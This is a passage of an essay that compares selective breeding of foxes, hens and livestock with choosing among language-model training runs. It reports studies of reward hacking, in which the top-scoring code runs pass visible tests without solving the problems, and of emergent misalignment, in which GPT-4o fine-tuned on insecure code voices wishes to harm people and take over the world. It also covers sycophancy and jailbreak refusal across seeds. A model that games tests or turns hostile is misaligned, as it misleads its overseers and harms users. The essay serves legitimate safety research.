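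The third condition is harder for Belyaev's hypothesis to meet. Nobody has reported that white-marked foxes in the tame line are tamer than the rest. Researchers studying rats bred for tameness looked for a connection and found that white spotting and tameness were not inherited together. The rat result is more informative than a comparison within the tame foxes would be. Most of those foxes already carry many of the genes for tameness, so they vary less in tameness, which makes any link with white patches harder to detect. Crossing tame and aggressive foxes would restore that variation.

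### Inbreeding, drift and the experimenter's eye

Without a link in individual animals, something other than shared genes may have spread the white patches. Trut considered inbreeding, which can expose a hidden trait by giving an animal two copies of a recessive gene from the same ancestor. She estimated the chance of this at only 2 to 7 percent for any gene in a given pup. More importantly, one copy of Star is enough to produce white patches, so the founders could not have carried the gene without showing them.

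Genetic drift, in which a gene becomes common in a small population by luck, is a different problem. Lord and colleagues identify three times when a small group of foxes founded a new population: the first Canadian farms, the export to Russia and Belyaev's experiment. Only the third could have made the tame line differ from other Russian farm foxes, since they all shared the first two. But drift would have continued during the experiment because so few males were bred in each generation, and Lord and colleagues say chance alone can explain even large differences between the lines.

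Trut's inbreeding figures give a rough way to check this. If a gene starts at frequency p, drift gives its later frequency a variance of about

F × p × (1 − p)

where F is the inbreeding coefficient, the probability that an animal's two copies of a gene come from the same ancestor. White patches in 1 percent of foxes imply that about 0.5 percent of the copies of the gene are Star, and white patches in 12 percent imply about 6 percent. With F at its highest reported value, 0.07, the standard deviation is 1.9 percentage points. Rare genes usually disappear through drift but occasionally become common, and a standard approximation that allows for this gives about a one in 50 chance of reaching 6 percent.

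Drift is therefore an unlikely explanation for Star, provided the founders carried the gene at the same rate as today's unselected foxes. It is more plausible given that the researchers could have noticed dozens of traits and would naturally have reported the ones that changed most. Unselected foxes also may not be a neutral comparison, because fur farmers who disliked white patches would have bred from fewer foxes that had them.

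Belyaev expected white patches and floppy ears to accompany tameness, and the experimenters grading pups for tameness could see their coats and ears. If they graded doglike pups slightly more generously, they would have selected for a doglike appearance without meaning to. Neither the embryo exchanges nor the aggressive line addresses this possibility. People who judge the tone or character of AI models could make the same mistake, so those grading the selected trait should not see the traits being studied as possible side effects.

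### The dispute over the syndrome

Several researchers replied to Lord and colleagues in 2020. Wright and colleagues, in *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, accepted some of the criticism of the fox experiment but thought the three conditions too strict. They saw good evidence that domestic animals share a small core of traits, whatever the cause, but agreed that there is little evidence for pleiotropy, in which one gene affects several traits. The archaeologist Melinda Zeder, in *Straw Foxes*, objected that Lord and colleagues had attacked an exaggerated version of the syndrome. Trut, Anastasiya Kharlamova and Yury Herbeck defended the experiment in *Belyaev's and PEI's Foxes*, arguing that friendly foxes on Canadian farms were not comparable to Belyaev's.

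Kukekova (2012) noted that farm foxes mostly kept a fearful or aggressive response to people after more than a century in captivity, despite their Canadian ancestry. Trut remembers most of the foxes she first tested as "fire-breathing dragons". Both accounts are consistent with a mostly hostile population that included a few calm foxes, which Belyaev bred from. *Some foxes can be domesticated thanks to breeding* reports that later genetic work by a University of Illinois team found no separate origin for the Novosibirsk foxes, so other farm foxes may have the same potential for tameness.

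In *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, Lord, Larson and Karlsson replied to Wright and colleagues by examining the comparisons behind the claim that all domestic animals have smaller brains than their wild relatives. Several of these comparisons used the wrong wild relative. Researchers had compared domestic horses with Przewalski's horses, which descend from early domestic horses, and alpacas with guanacos, although alpacas descend from vicuñas. Lord and her co-authors add that hardly anyone has estimated how much two populations would differ if they had diverged genetically to the same degree without domestication. They accept tameness as the one trait common to all domestic animals, because people define domestic species partly by it.

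This part of the dispute is partly about what counts as a syndrome. If it is just a set of traits that many domestic animals share, changes in diet, shelter and later breeding could all contribute to it. Belyaev made the stronger claim that selecting for tameness causes the other traits. Wright and colleagues defend the looser definition but offer little support for Belyaev's claim, which is the only one of the two that would be a precedent for developers who change one disposition by selecting on another.

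Researchers don't even agree on which traits belong on the list. Lord and colleagues compared ten publications and found no trait that appeared in all of them. Coat colour appeared in eight, and brain size and jaw length in seven each. Many examples also come from modern breeds. Bulldogs, for instance, have short faces because of recent methodical selection by breeders, so this trait in bulldogs tells us little about what happened when people first kept dogs.

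The proposed mechanisms differ in what they suppose people selected:

- Belyaev thought that the genes behind behaviour also regulate hormones and early development, so selecting for tameness disturbs many traits together.
- The neural crest hypothesis attributes the syndrome to changes in a group of embryonic cells that later form pigment cells, parts of the face and part of the adrenal glands. The late pigment cells in foxes with Star fit this idea, but they don't show that the same change makes a fox tame.
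- Another hypothesis is that adults keep juvenile traits because development slows. Tame fox pups first show fear after nine weeks or more, compared with six weeks in other foxes, which gives them longer to get used to people. But they open their eyes earlier, so their development hasn't slowed as a whole.
- *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* attributes the shared changes to the end of wild patterns of mating and reproduction. In captivity, for example, males no longer need to fight for mates. On this account, people who never thought about tameness could still have caused the syndrome by deciding which animals bred.

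Later evidence has also weakened the claim that selection for tameness changed the foxes' skulls. Trut's group had found shorter, wider snouts in the tame line. In 2021 Timothy Kistner and colleagues compared skulls from the tame and unselected lines with those of wild foxes from eastern Canada. The two farmed lines differed little from each other, and both differed more from the wild foxes. Selection in Novosibirsk can't have caused a difference that the unselected line shares, so it must have come from something common to both lines, such as breeding on fur farms, diet or life in cages.

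Genetic studies have had more success with behaviour than with the domestication syndrome. Geneticists have linked several regions of fox chromosome 12 to tameness, and some resemble regions involved in the domestication of dogs. When researchers sequenced ten foxes from each of three lines, the tame line had diverged most genetically from the other two. Selection would produce this divergence, but so would genetic drift in a closed line.

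### Muir's hens

The fox experiment selected for how animals treated people. A poultry experiment by William Muir of Purdue University dealt with how animals treat one another, and the side effects of selection killed many of the birds. Hens that share a cage may peck each other to death, so farmers often trim their beaks. A breeder who keeps the best individual layers does not consider how they treat their cagemates.

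In *Group Selection for Adaptation to Multiple-Hen Cages* (1996), Muir described a different rule, which he had followed since 1982. He put daughters of the same cock in a cage together, left their beaks intact, and kept or rejected each family as a group. Within a few generations, annual mortality in these cages fell from 68 percent to 8.8 percent, about the same as the 9.1 percent among unselected hens that lived alone, where other hens could not peck them.

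Egg production also rose, from 91 to 237 eggs a year per hen placed in the cages, a factor of 2.6. Average survival roughly doubled, from 169 days to 348, while the number of eggs laid per day of life rose by a little over a quarter. Most of the gain therefore came from hens living longer, and a breeder who measured only how fast the surviving hens laid would have missed it.

The selected and unselected lines came from the same stock and had similar numbers of breeding birds, so founder stock and inbreeding probably do not explain the difference between them. But the unselected hens in this comparison lived alone, so it could not rule out that a bad year in the shared cages had raised the early figure of 68 percent. John Craig and Muir addressed this in a second paper that year by keeping hens with intact beaks in cages of 12. Mortality was 20 percent in Muir's line, 54 percent in the unselected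 line, and 89 percent in a commercial strain bred for the egg production of individual hens.

The gap between 20 and 54 percent is good evidence for Muir's method, because the two lines shared founders and cages. The gap between 54 and 89 percent is weaker evidence against selecting individuals, because the commercial strain had different founders and breeding history. Muir later compared the two approaches more fairly, in Japanese quail from one stock. Deaths increased and weight did not improve when he chose birds for their own weight alone, but weight rose without the increase in deaths when he also counted each bird's effect on the weight of its cagemates.

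Choosing the best layers from shared cages can directly favour aggression, because a hen that drives others from the feed may lay more eggs. A hen caged alone gains nothing from bullying, so choosing the best layers there doesn't directly favour it. Aggression may still increase, either through drift or because some of the same genes affect both aggression and laying.

The same distinction applies to AI agents that work alongside one another. If each agent's score depends partly on taking computing time or credit from others, choosing the top scorer rewards that behaviour. Testing each agent alone removes the reward, but the developer still won't know how the chosen agent treats others. To study this, researchers would need to apply both selection rules starting from the same model, then test all the resulting agents in groups. They would also need to vary each agent's partners, since a mild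 agent might score poorly only because of an aggressive neighbour.

### The costs of breeding for production

Commercial breeding provides a longer record of side effects, though with fewer controls. Rauw, Kanis and colleagues reviewed more than 100 publications on chickens, turkeys, pigs and dairy cattle in *Undesirable Side Effects of Selection for High Production Efficiency in Farm Animals* (1998). Chickens bred for fast growth had more leg problems and heart failure. High-yielding cows were less fertile and more prone to mastitis, an infection of the udder. The breeders were selecting for more meat and milk and did not intend these effects.

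The review's main explanation is that an animal has limited resources. If selection directs more of them to growth or milk, fewer remain for coping with disease and stress. This explanation predicts that many kinds of health problem will increase together, but it does not identify the genes responsible. It also suggests that the harm depends on conditions, because an animal with plenty of good food and little exposure to disease may not run short of resources.

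In one well-studied case, a single gene causes the side effect. Pigs with one copy of a variant of the halothane gene tend to be leaner, so breeders who selected for lean meat made the variant more common. Pigs with two copies can die of stress on the way to slaughter. Breeders first identified these pigs by giving them halothane, an anaesthetic that makes their muscles go rigid, but the test usually missed pigs with one copy. After geneticists developed a DNA test in the early 1990s, breeders could find those pigs too, remove the variant, and still select for leanness through other genes.

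Many of the other associations in the review have several possible explanations. Modern farms differ from older ones in feed, crowding and veterinary care as well as in their animals. A popular breeding male can spread an unrelated defect to thousands of offspring, and inbreeding can reduce fertility whatever trait the breeder selects for. Comparing today's cows with those of 50 years ago can't separate these causes.

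Selecting in two directions from the same population gives a clearer answer. Bjørg Heringstad and colleagues reported such an experiment on Norwegian dairy cattle in 2003. Breeding for high protein yield increased the cows' genetic risk of mastitis, and breeding against mastitis reduced it. Both groups came from one breed and lived at the same time, so neither older farming methods nor different founders could explain the difference in risk. Norway's dairy breeders had included mastitis in their selection index since the 1970s, which was possible because vets recorded each case.

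### The same designs for models

A comparable experiment on models could borrow the best features of these designs. Every line would start from the same weights, to rule out differences in founder stock. Each would get the same amount and kind of further training, just as animals in a fair comparison get the same feed. Otherwise, researchers might attribute to selection a change that came from differences in training. They would also need to choose the unscored dispositions before seeing the results, so that they couldn't report only those that changed most.

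Like inbreeding, training each new model on its predecessor's answers can make a lineage less varied, which could look like an effect of selection. Using the same outside data for every lineage would avoid this. The comparison with inbreeding is inexact because a model doesn't carry two copies of each weight.

With only one selected line and one unselected line, chance is the hardest problem to solve. Suppose researchers ran the earlier coding and flattery example, with 20 candidates per generation and full inheritance, alongside an unselected line that continues from a random candidate each generation. Both lines would drift by chance. The table compares the expected gap in flattery between the lines with the standard deviation that chance gives that gap, in the same units as before.

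| Comparison after five generations | Expected gap | Standard deviation from chance |
|---|---|---|
| One line of best coders and one unselected line | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| One line of best coders and one of worst coders | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| Three lines of best coders and three of worst coders | 7.5 | 1.7 |

The first design is like comparing Belyaev's tame line with his unselected one, and it can't reliably detect even this large an effect. Selecting in both directions doubles the expected gap but takes about twice the compute. The third design would usually give a clear answer, but it takes 600 training runs, so it is practical only with small models or short periods of further training. Selecting the worst coders also assumes that the relationship between coding ability and flattery is the same at both ends of the scale. A model that codes badly because its training failed may flatter less because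 it can no longer follow what the user is saying, so researchers would have to exclude failed runs from every line by the same rule.

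## Experiments on models that score alike and behave differently

Researchers train the same model many times and compare the results to find out whether models vary enough for selection to work, as Belyaev's foxes did.

### Runs that match on the usual test

For *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, 100 times. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. The examples here were pairs of sentences, and the model had to classify whether the first implied the second. All 100 runs started from the same BERT weights and used the same examples. They differed only in the order of the examples and in the random starting weights of a small added component that produced the classification.

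All 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on new sentence pairs of the usual kind. The researchers also tested them on pairs meant to catch models that rely on shared words. For example, "The nurse thanked the pilot" doesn't imply "The pilot thanked the nurse", although the words are the same. Accuracy on pairs like this ranged from 0 to 66 percent. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work on the same models. That work found that the models that used word order and those that ignored it lie in separate basins, or regions of low loss with higher loss between them. The 100 models may therefore have been closer to a mixture of two breeds than to one population with a bell-shaped distribution.

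D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave this problem its usual name, underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Training is underspecified when the data and the score don't determine which of many equally good models will result. They too found that models differing only in their seed could match in overall accuracy and still disagree on individual predictions and on measures of bias.

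A developer who picked one of the 100 BERT models by its usual score could have ended up with any accuracy on the swapped sentences, so a large founder effect is possible. The ranges don't show whether higher scorers tended to do better or worse on the swaps, so we can't tell whether choosing by score would raise or lower that accuracy.

Scores may also vary less between runs than they appear to. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports on fine-tuning two sizes of BERT to recognise paraphrases, with 1,000 runs for each size. For the smaller BERT, error rates on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but most of this variation came from luck with the particular test questions. The real differences between runs had an estimated standard deviation of 0.21 points. The 15 percent of runs with the best validation scores were only 0.09 percent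 better than average on the test set.

The breeder's equation gives about the same figure. Real differences make up roughly 7 percent of the variance (0.21² ÷ 0.80²), and keeping the best 15 percent gives a selection intensity of 1.55. If validation scores vary as much as test scores, the expected gain is 0.07 × 1.55 × 0.80, or about 0.09 points. A developer choosing among these runs by score would be choosing almost at random. For the larger BERT, real differences made up about 86 percent of the variance, so choosing by score would mostly have picked models that really were better.

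Fine-tuned models share most of their training history, whereas *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained from scratch. It used ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with the same data, code and settings but different seeds. Scores on multiple-choice tests were mostly consistent across seeds, but individual answers were not. Two finished models of the same size typically had a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

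Two of the 50 runs were outliers, both at the largest size and with spikes in the loss. A developer would probably have culled them. Statistics computed from the weights showed that these runs had gone wrong well before their scores fell. However, van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict a run's final score reliably, so culling by this method would save little computing. Measures of gender bias varied widely, which they attribute more to unreliable tests than to real differences. They did not train these models to refuse anything, so the runs can't show how safety-relevant dispositions vary.

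### Refusal across seeds and checkpoints

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* covers 150 models of one billion weights each. For each of 25 data recipes, the researchers took three pretraining runs (the long first stage of training, on general text). They gave each of these 75 models the same post-training twice, with a different seed for the order of the examples each time. The post-training included examples of refusing harmful requests. They then gave every model 3,212 harmful requests, 20 times each, and compared how often the models refused each request.

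| What two models have in common | Correlation in which requests they refuse |
|---|---|
| Pretraining run (and therefore recipe) | 0.984 |
| Recipe only | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

These figures are corrected for the randomness of the answers. Two models built on the same pretrained weights refuse nearly the same requests. Models from separate runs of the same training recipe are only slightly more alike than models trained on different data.

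The researchers also repeated one pretraining run with its original seed on their own computers. Small variations in how graphics processors carry out calculations changed the course of training. Models built on the original and the repeats had a correlation of 0.844, compared with 0.814 for different seeds of the same recipe. Recording the seed therefore isn't enough to reproduce a run's peculiarities.

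How often a model refuses overall depends more on the recipe, which accounts for about half of the variance between models. The pretraining run accounts for 32 percent and the post-training seed for 19 percent, though both estimates are rough. A model's overall refusal rate is typically 3.4 percentage points from its recipe's average. A developer choosing among models from the same recipe would find that they differ modestly in how often they refuse and more in what they refuse.

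Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) studied seeds and checkpoints together in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned two small models on two sets of ordinary, harmless instructions. For each combination of model and dataset, they trained five seeds for five passes through the data, saved a checkpoint after each pass, and tested the checkpoints on 440 unsafe requests. The widest spread between seeds came after the fourth pass in one combination, when the model from one seed complied with 73 percent of the requests and the model from another complied with 82 percent. Every combination became more compliant than the original model, and further passes either raised the rate or left it unchanged. A developer who picks a later checkpoint because it follows ordinary instructions better could therefore also get one that refuses fewer unsafe requests.

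Some of that spread may be measurement noise. A language model chooses words partly at random, and a number called the temperature sets how random the choice is. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that decisions to refuse flipped between attempts at an average rate of 19.4 percent at a temperature of 1.0 and 7.8 percent at 0. If researchers test each model only once per request, they can easily mistake these flips for a difference between siblings.

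Other dispositions also vary between training runs. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found that scores for human-like cognitive biases varied moderately across three fine-tuning seeds, slightly more than scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, found that the training step at which a model starts reward hacking varies substantially between repeated runs of the same recipe. Checkpoints from the same step of two runs can therefore differ in whether they reward hack.

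Models can also differ in ways that appear only after the developer has chosen between them. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), researchers continued training one partly trained model on several different sets of text, each about 1 percent as long as its training so far, and then gave every branch the same post-training. According to the summary in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, the branches showed similar refusal behavior after the first stage of post-training but different refusal behavior after the next. A developer who compared their refusals after the first stage would have had no reason to prefer any one branch.

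The researchers in these studies trained and measured siblings but did not choose one for release by its benchmark score. The studies show that siblings vary in ways selection could act on, and that this variation is passed on through the weights. To predict how choosing by a benchmark would affect refusal, we would also need to know how benchmark scores and refusal correlate among siblings. We could estimate that from the 150 models, because their weights are public. The 75 pretraining runs allow 50 independent comparisons within recipes, which is about the number needed to detect a correlation of 0.4, according to the earlier calculation.

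### Choosing the least sycophantic candidate

In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) ranked candidates by sycophancy, meaning excessive flattery or approval of the user, and measured how firmly the ones they chose refused harmful requests. Developers might hope that a less sycophantic model would also refuse such requests more firmly.

The researchers used three Qwen3.5 models, with 2, 9 and 35 billion weights. They used a sparse autoencoder to separate each model's internal activity into many distinct features, and picked the feature that differed most between sycophantic and independent answers to the same questions. Then they fine-tuned the model on 1,000 sycophantic answers and 1,000 ordinary ones while adding that feature to its activity.

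Because the researchers supplied the feature during training, the weights had to change less to produce sycophantic answers. When the researchers stopped supplying it, the models were less sycophantic than models given ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers. Subtracting the feature at modest strengths had the opposite effect.

The researchers made one candidate for each strength at which they added or subtracted the feature. They tried 13 positive strengths in the smallest and largest models and 18 in the middle one, and matched each with a negative strength. They used the same training seed throughout. To measure sycophancy, they gave each candidate 400 questions and had another language model judge the answers.

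They also rejected candidates if more than 4.5 percent of the answers were repetitive or too unclear to judge. Such answers do not count as sycophantic, and the models began to repeat themselves at high strengths, so a ranking without this screen could have favoured a broken model.

The researchers tested refusal with 296 clearly harmful requests. They chose the candidates for this test without using refusal results, but only some of the candidates were the extremes of a ranking. For the 9-billion-parameter model, they took the least sycophantic candidate that passed the screen, and for the other two models they used a fixed strength of 5. The candidates with the feature subtracted were the most sycophantic ones at each size.

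In the 2-billion model, sycophancy fell by 43 percentage points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but refusal also fell by 7.1 points. In the 9-billion model, sycophancy fell sharply and refusal fell slightly. In the 35-billion model, sycophancy fell by 53.5 points and refusal rose by 1.7, or five requests out of 296. The most sycophantic candidates refused about as often as models given ordinary fine-tuning, except in the 2-billion model, where refusal declined modestly. The lack of a consistent link between sycophancy and refusal is more striking because the two tests overlap, with harmful requests making up 57 of the 400 questions used to measure sycophancy.

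Wang and colleagues then added a sentence or two of pressure to each harmful request, such as an appeal to the user's trust in the assistant. For this test they used strengths of 10, 80 and 30. The table gives the share of requests each model refused.

| Model size (billions of weights) | Type of request | Before fine-tuning | After ordinary fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with the feature added |
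|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Direct | 41.9% | 41.9% | 75.7% |
| 2 | With pressure | 65.2% | 57.4% | 75.0% |
| 9 | Direct | 87.2% | 78.4% | 76.7% |
| 9 | With pressure | 90.9% | 65.5% | 80.1% |
| 35 | Direct | 88.9% | 80.4% | 85.8% |
| 35 | With pressure | 91.9% | 64.2% | 90.5% |

Refusal under pressure recovered at all three sizes, so the two dispositions seem to be connected when the user is pushing for an answer. But the researchers call their revised settings exploratory, so a developer who ranked candidates on sycophancy alone might not get the same gains. Oddly, before fine-tuning, all three models refused more often with the added pressure than without it, which suggests that the wording itself can make a model more cautious.

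The results for the 2-billion-parameter model depend heavily on which candidate we look at. Its refusal of direct requests fell at a strength of 5, but at a strength of 10 it was about 34 points higher than after ordinary fine-tuning, so no single correlation would describe both results.

The researchers made the candidates differ by changing the strength of the added feature, so these differences came mainly from the training settings rather than from chance. Ranking the candidates by sycophancy then amounted to choosing a strength. The experiment used only one seed, so it can't show how much sycophancy or refusal would vary by chance at a given strength.

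Controls using random features make the cause even less certain. At small strengths, only the chosen feature clearly separated more sycophantic from less sycophantic candidates at all three sizes. But random features sometimes raised direct refusal as much as the chosen feature did, or more. Part of the effect on refusal may therefore come from disturbing the model during training, regardless of how the disturbance affects sycophancy.

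The study gives developers good reason to measure refusal separately after reducing sycophancy. To learn the effect of choosing the least sycophantic run, researchers would need to train many seeds at one setting and compare that run with randomly chosen ones.

### Other choices by a single score

A table in *hacktrace* (2026), a study of reward hacking in code generation, comes closer to a choice among sibling runs. It lists ten seeds at each of two values of a training parameter, λ, with the share of problems on which each run's code passed the visible tests and the share on which it passed all the tests. With λ at 0, seven runs ended in reward hacking, two collapsed and one stayed honest. The seven passed the visible tests on at least 90 percent of problems and all the tests on 1.7 percent. The honest run passed the visible tests on 8.3 percent, so anyone choosing by that score would have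 discarded it.

With λ at 10, seven of the ten runs were honest, two hacked and one collapsed. The two hacking runs had the highest scores on the visible tests. The top scorer passed the visible tests on 91.7 percent of problems but passed all the tests on only 6.7 percent, while the ten runs passed all the tests on an average of 28.5 percent. A developer who picked one of the ten runs at random would have had a seven in ten chance of releasing an honest model, but one who picked the top scorer would have released a model that hacks.

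From the correlation formula, we would have expected the top scorer to do slightly better than average on the full tests. Visible and full scores have a correlation of about +0.24 across these ten runs, mostly because the collapsed run scored zero on both. But the relationship among ordinary candidates didn't hold at the top, which is the problem with extrapolation described earlier. Ten seeds are few, and another ten might have included a run that scored high on the visible tests without hacking. The selection criterion also rewarded the hacking directly, so the hacking wasn't an unrelated trait that came along with the selected one.

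Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested checkpoint selection on a larger scale. They fine-tuned models of 1.7 to 14 billion weights, mostly on mathematics, and saved between 10 and 31 checkpoints per run. In a typical run, the best checkpoint was 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the worst. But when they selected checkpoints in 60 of the runs by accuracy on about 300 validation examples, the selected checkpoints did only 0.01 points better on new questions than the last checkpoint, with a confidence interval from −0.33 to +0.35.

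Choosing by the lowest validation loss gave checkpoints that were 0.70 points less accurate than the last one. Chang and colleagues confirmed this on 12 new runs with commonsense questions, where the deficit was 0.96 points. Choosing for low loss therefore gave lower accuracy, even though developers often use loss as a stand-in for accuracy. The researchers compared the chosen checkpoint only with the last one, whereas a geneticist would want a comparison with a random checkpoint, which might have done worse than either. They also measured only ability, not whether refusal or flattery would shift.

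*Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment* (2026) does include a random baseline, but for training data. Models trained on examples that a program chose by loss or quality were more helpful and refused more harmful requests than models trained on random examples. They were also more long-winded and refused more harmless requests. The experiment did not involve choosing among finished models, so these side effects came from training on the chosen data.

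### Emergent misalignment

The best-known evidence that dispositions are linked also comes from training. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security flaws. Its answers to unrelated questions then expressed a willingness to harm people and a wish to take over the world, although the training examples mentioned neither. A version trained on secure code did not give such answers. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

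Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the first headline figure, about 20 percent misaligned answers, came from eight questions picked because they showed interesting behaviour. The rate was 6 percent on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tried 12 open models, training each on secure and insecure code with two seeds. They compared the two versions on 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal.

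Two of the 12 models, both with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned with both seeds. Three did so with only one seed, and the other seven showed no reliable effect. A significant result for one seed but not the other doesn't prove that the seeds differ, because the second result may fall just short of the threshold. But the effect sizes did vary. In the largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, the insecure version scored 3.1 points below the secure one on a ten-point scale with one seed and 4.4 points below with the other.

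Other kinds of bad data have similar effects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in several fields, with three seeds for each dataset. Wrong advice made the model broadly misaligned, but correct advice did not. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions in 27 to 35 percent of attempts.

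The OpenAI researchers explain this through personas. A model learns from human writing how different kinds of people talk, and training on bad advice may strengthen internal features associated with a malicious persona. Other researchers think that fine-tuning erodes earlier safety training, or that training produces generally bad behavior more easily than bad behavior in a single field. These explanations could all be partly right.

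*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that fine-tuned models with the same overall rate of misalignment can misbehave in different ways, whereas the other studies all treat misalignment as something general. It measured eight kinds of behaviour separately across eight open models and 13 datasets. A developer can't assume that a link between bad advice and one of these behaviours extends to the others.

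Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints throughout fine-tuning and looked for the last one with no significant misalignment. On average, that checkpoint had already acquired 93 percent of the skill of writing insecure code. In one DeepSeek run, it came at step 8 of 40. A developer who picked checkpoints by that skill alone would tend to choose later ones, which are slightly more skilled but much more misaligned. A developer who also tested for misalignment could stop early. However, a small test can miss a small effect, so a checkpoint with no significant misalignment may still be slightly misaligned.

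This link between skill and misalignment exists because both increase during training. It applies to a developer choosing when to stop, but not necessarily to one choosing among runs that stopped at the same step.

### Links under training and links among runs

Fine-tuning on insecure code changes every model that goes through it, but choosing among finished models depends on how they still differ after the same training. A richer feed may make every sheep in a flock both heavier and fatter, but we can't infer from this whether the heaviest sheep on that feed is also the fattest.

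Suppose researchers train one group of models on ordinary code and another on insecure code. On average, the second group scores three standard deviations higher on both writing insecure code and hostility to users. Within each group, the two traits are unrelated. If the researchers pool the groups in equal numbers, they will find a correlation of 0.69 between the traits, all of it due to the difference in training. But a developer who takes 20 models from the second group and picks the one that writes the most secure code can expect no reduction in hostility.

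The link could also be stronger among runs than this example suggests. The persona account makes it plausible that one persona feature drives both traits and that seeds differ in how far they strengthen it. If so, runs that write more insecure code should also be more hostile. To test this, researchers would need to train dozens of runs on the same data for the same number of steps and correlate the two traits. The studies above used only two or three seeds per model, which is too few.

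Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, hoping to find a run that learned the advice just as well but became less misaligned. When they tested few answers, they found pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better behaviour elsewhere, but the gap between the two shrank as they tested more answers.

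In these runs, broad misalignment mostly tracked how well the model had learned the bad advice, so a developer had little other variation to select from. This suggests that training several versions and keeping the best-behaved one may not do much to avoid the problem. But Zhang and colleagues' versions of this model differed in schedule and all had the same pretraining, and the refusal experiments show that changing the pretraining run can matter much more than changing what comes after it.

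None of the experiments described here compares selected models with randomly chosen ones over several generations of weights. The simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues included a randomly chosen population and ran for many generations, but it selected prompts for a model whose weights never changed. The BERT experiment compared the top 15 percent of runs with the average, but only for one generation and one kind of score. Model research has no counterpart yet to Belyaev's unselected line of foxes, so nobody has measured how much repeatedly selecting models by benchmark score would change a disposition such as flattery, or whether the change would persist through the training that follows each selection.

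## Records of how released models were chosen

Some developers describe in a paper how they chose which model to release, and occasionally a company explains its choice publicly after a release goes wrong. We can learn from these accounts what the developers selected on. To find out what effect their choice had, we would also need to know how the rejected candidates behave.

### Three papers that document the choice

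In *Paritok-4B*, Shi and Chen (2026) present a small model that shortens the files and command output a coding agent would otherwise reread in full at every turn. They explain which checkpoint they released and why. *Agaram 2.5B* also explains the choice of checkpoint for the Tamil model, and *PragReST* does so for a method of teaching models to grasp implied meanings.

| | Paritok-4B | Agaram 2.5B | PragReST |
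|---|---|---|---|
| What decided the choice | Four tests on real workloads, after a comparison of five checkpoints | A rule fixed in advance, then a manual reading of answers | Accuracy on new questions, graded by the training reward |
| Who decided | The two researchers | The first author | A fixed procedure |
| What they waived or overrode | Published scores that slightly favour another checkpoint | One identity question, and half of a final test | Nothing |
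| A trait outside the criterion | Whether warnings in code comments survive shortening | Refusal of harmful requests | Flattery |

Shi and Chen compared the last five checkpoints of one run on 100 excerpts from code that the model had not trained on. The larger teacher model that had written the training examples had also processed these excerpts, dropping 41 and shortening the rest.

| Step | Length after shortening | Excerpts dropped, of the teacher's 41 | Similarity to the teacher's text |
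|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 23.3% | 12 | 30.1 |
| 2,000 (released) | 23.6% | 10 | 34.2 |
| 2,200 | 22.1% | 13 | 33.2 |
| 2,400 | 23.1% | 10 | 34.4 |
| 2,538 (last) | 25.0% | 8 | 34.8 |

Shi and Chen released step 2,000 because it was the only checkpoint that passed all four tests on real workloads. They say that anyone repeating their comparison on excerpts would instead pick step 2,200, which correctly dropped three more excerpts than step 2,000. Neither result is strong evidence that one checkpoint is better. A difference of three excerpts could easily be luck, and if five equally good checkpoints each had a one in five chance of passing all four tests, exactly one would pass about 41 percent of the time.

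They also considered it a flaw in the last checkpoint that, on one workload, it shortened the most important material more than the next most important. It may have learned this from the teacher, which had cut the top level to a median of 38 percent of its length and the next level to 41 percent, although it had been instructed to shorten the top level less. All five checkpoints trained on the teacher's examples, so the others may do the same to a lesser degree.

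Because the table includes the rejected checkpoints, we can see what a different criterion would have selected. A developer who chose by similarity to the teacher's text would have released the last checkpoint, which correctly dropped the fewest excerpts. Across the five checkpoints, the two measures had a correlation of about −0.65. Five checkpoints from one run are far too few to establish a link, but a similar table for flattery or refusal would be very useful.

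The record of an earlier choice is less complete. Shi and Chen had trained three starting models, with 3, 4 and 7 billion weights, and kept the 4-billion model, partly because the largest would not fit comfortably on the graphics card they expected customers to use. The two they rejected were trained with a setting that makes models drop too much. Shi and Chen later retrained only the 4-billion model without that setting and published test outputs only for that model, so the record doesn't show how the other two would have compared.

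In the Tamil project, every checkpoint that came close to qualifying failed the waived identity question, so choosing among them could not cause or remove the fault.

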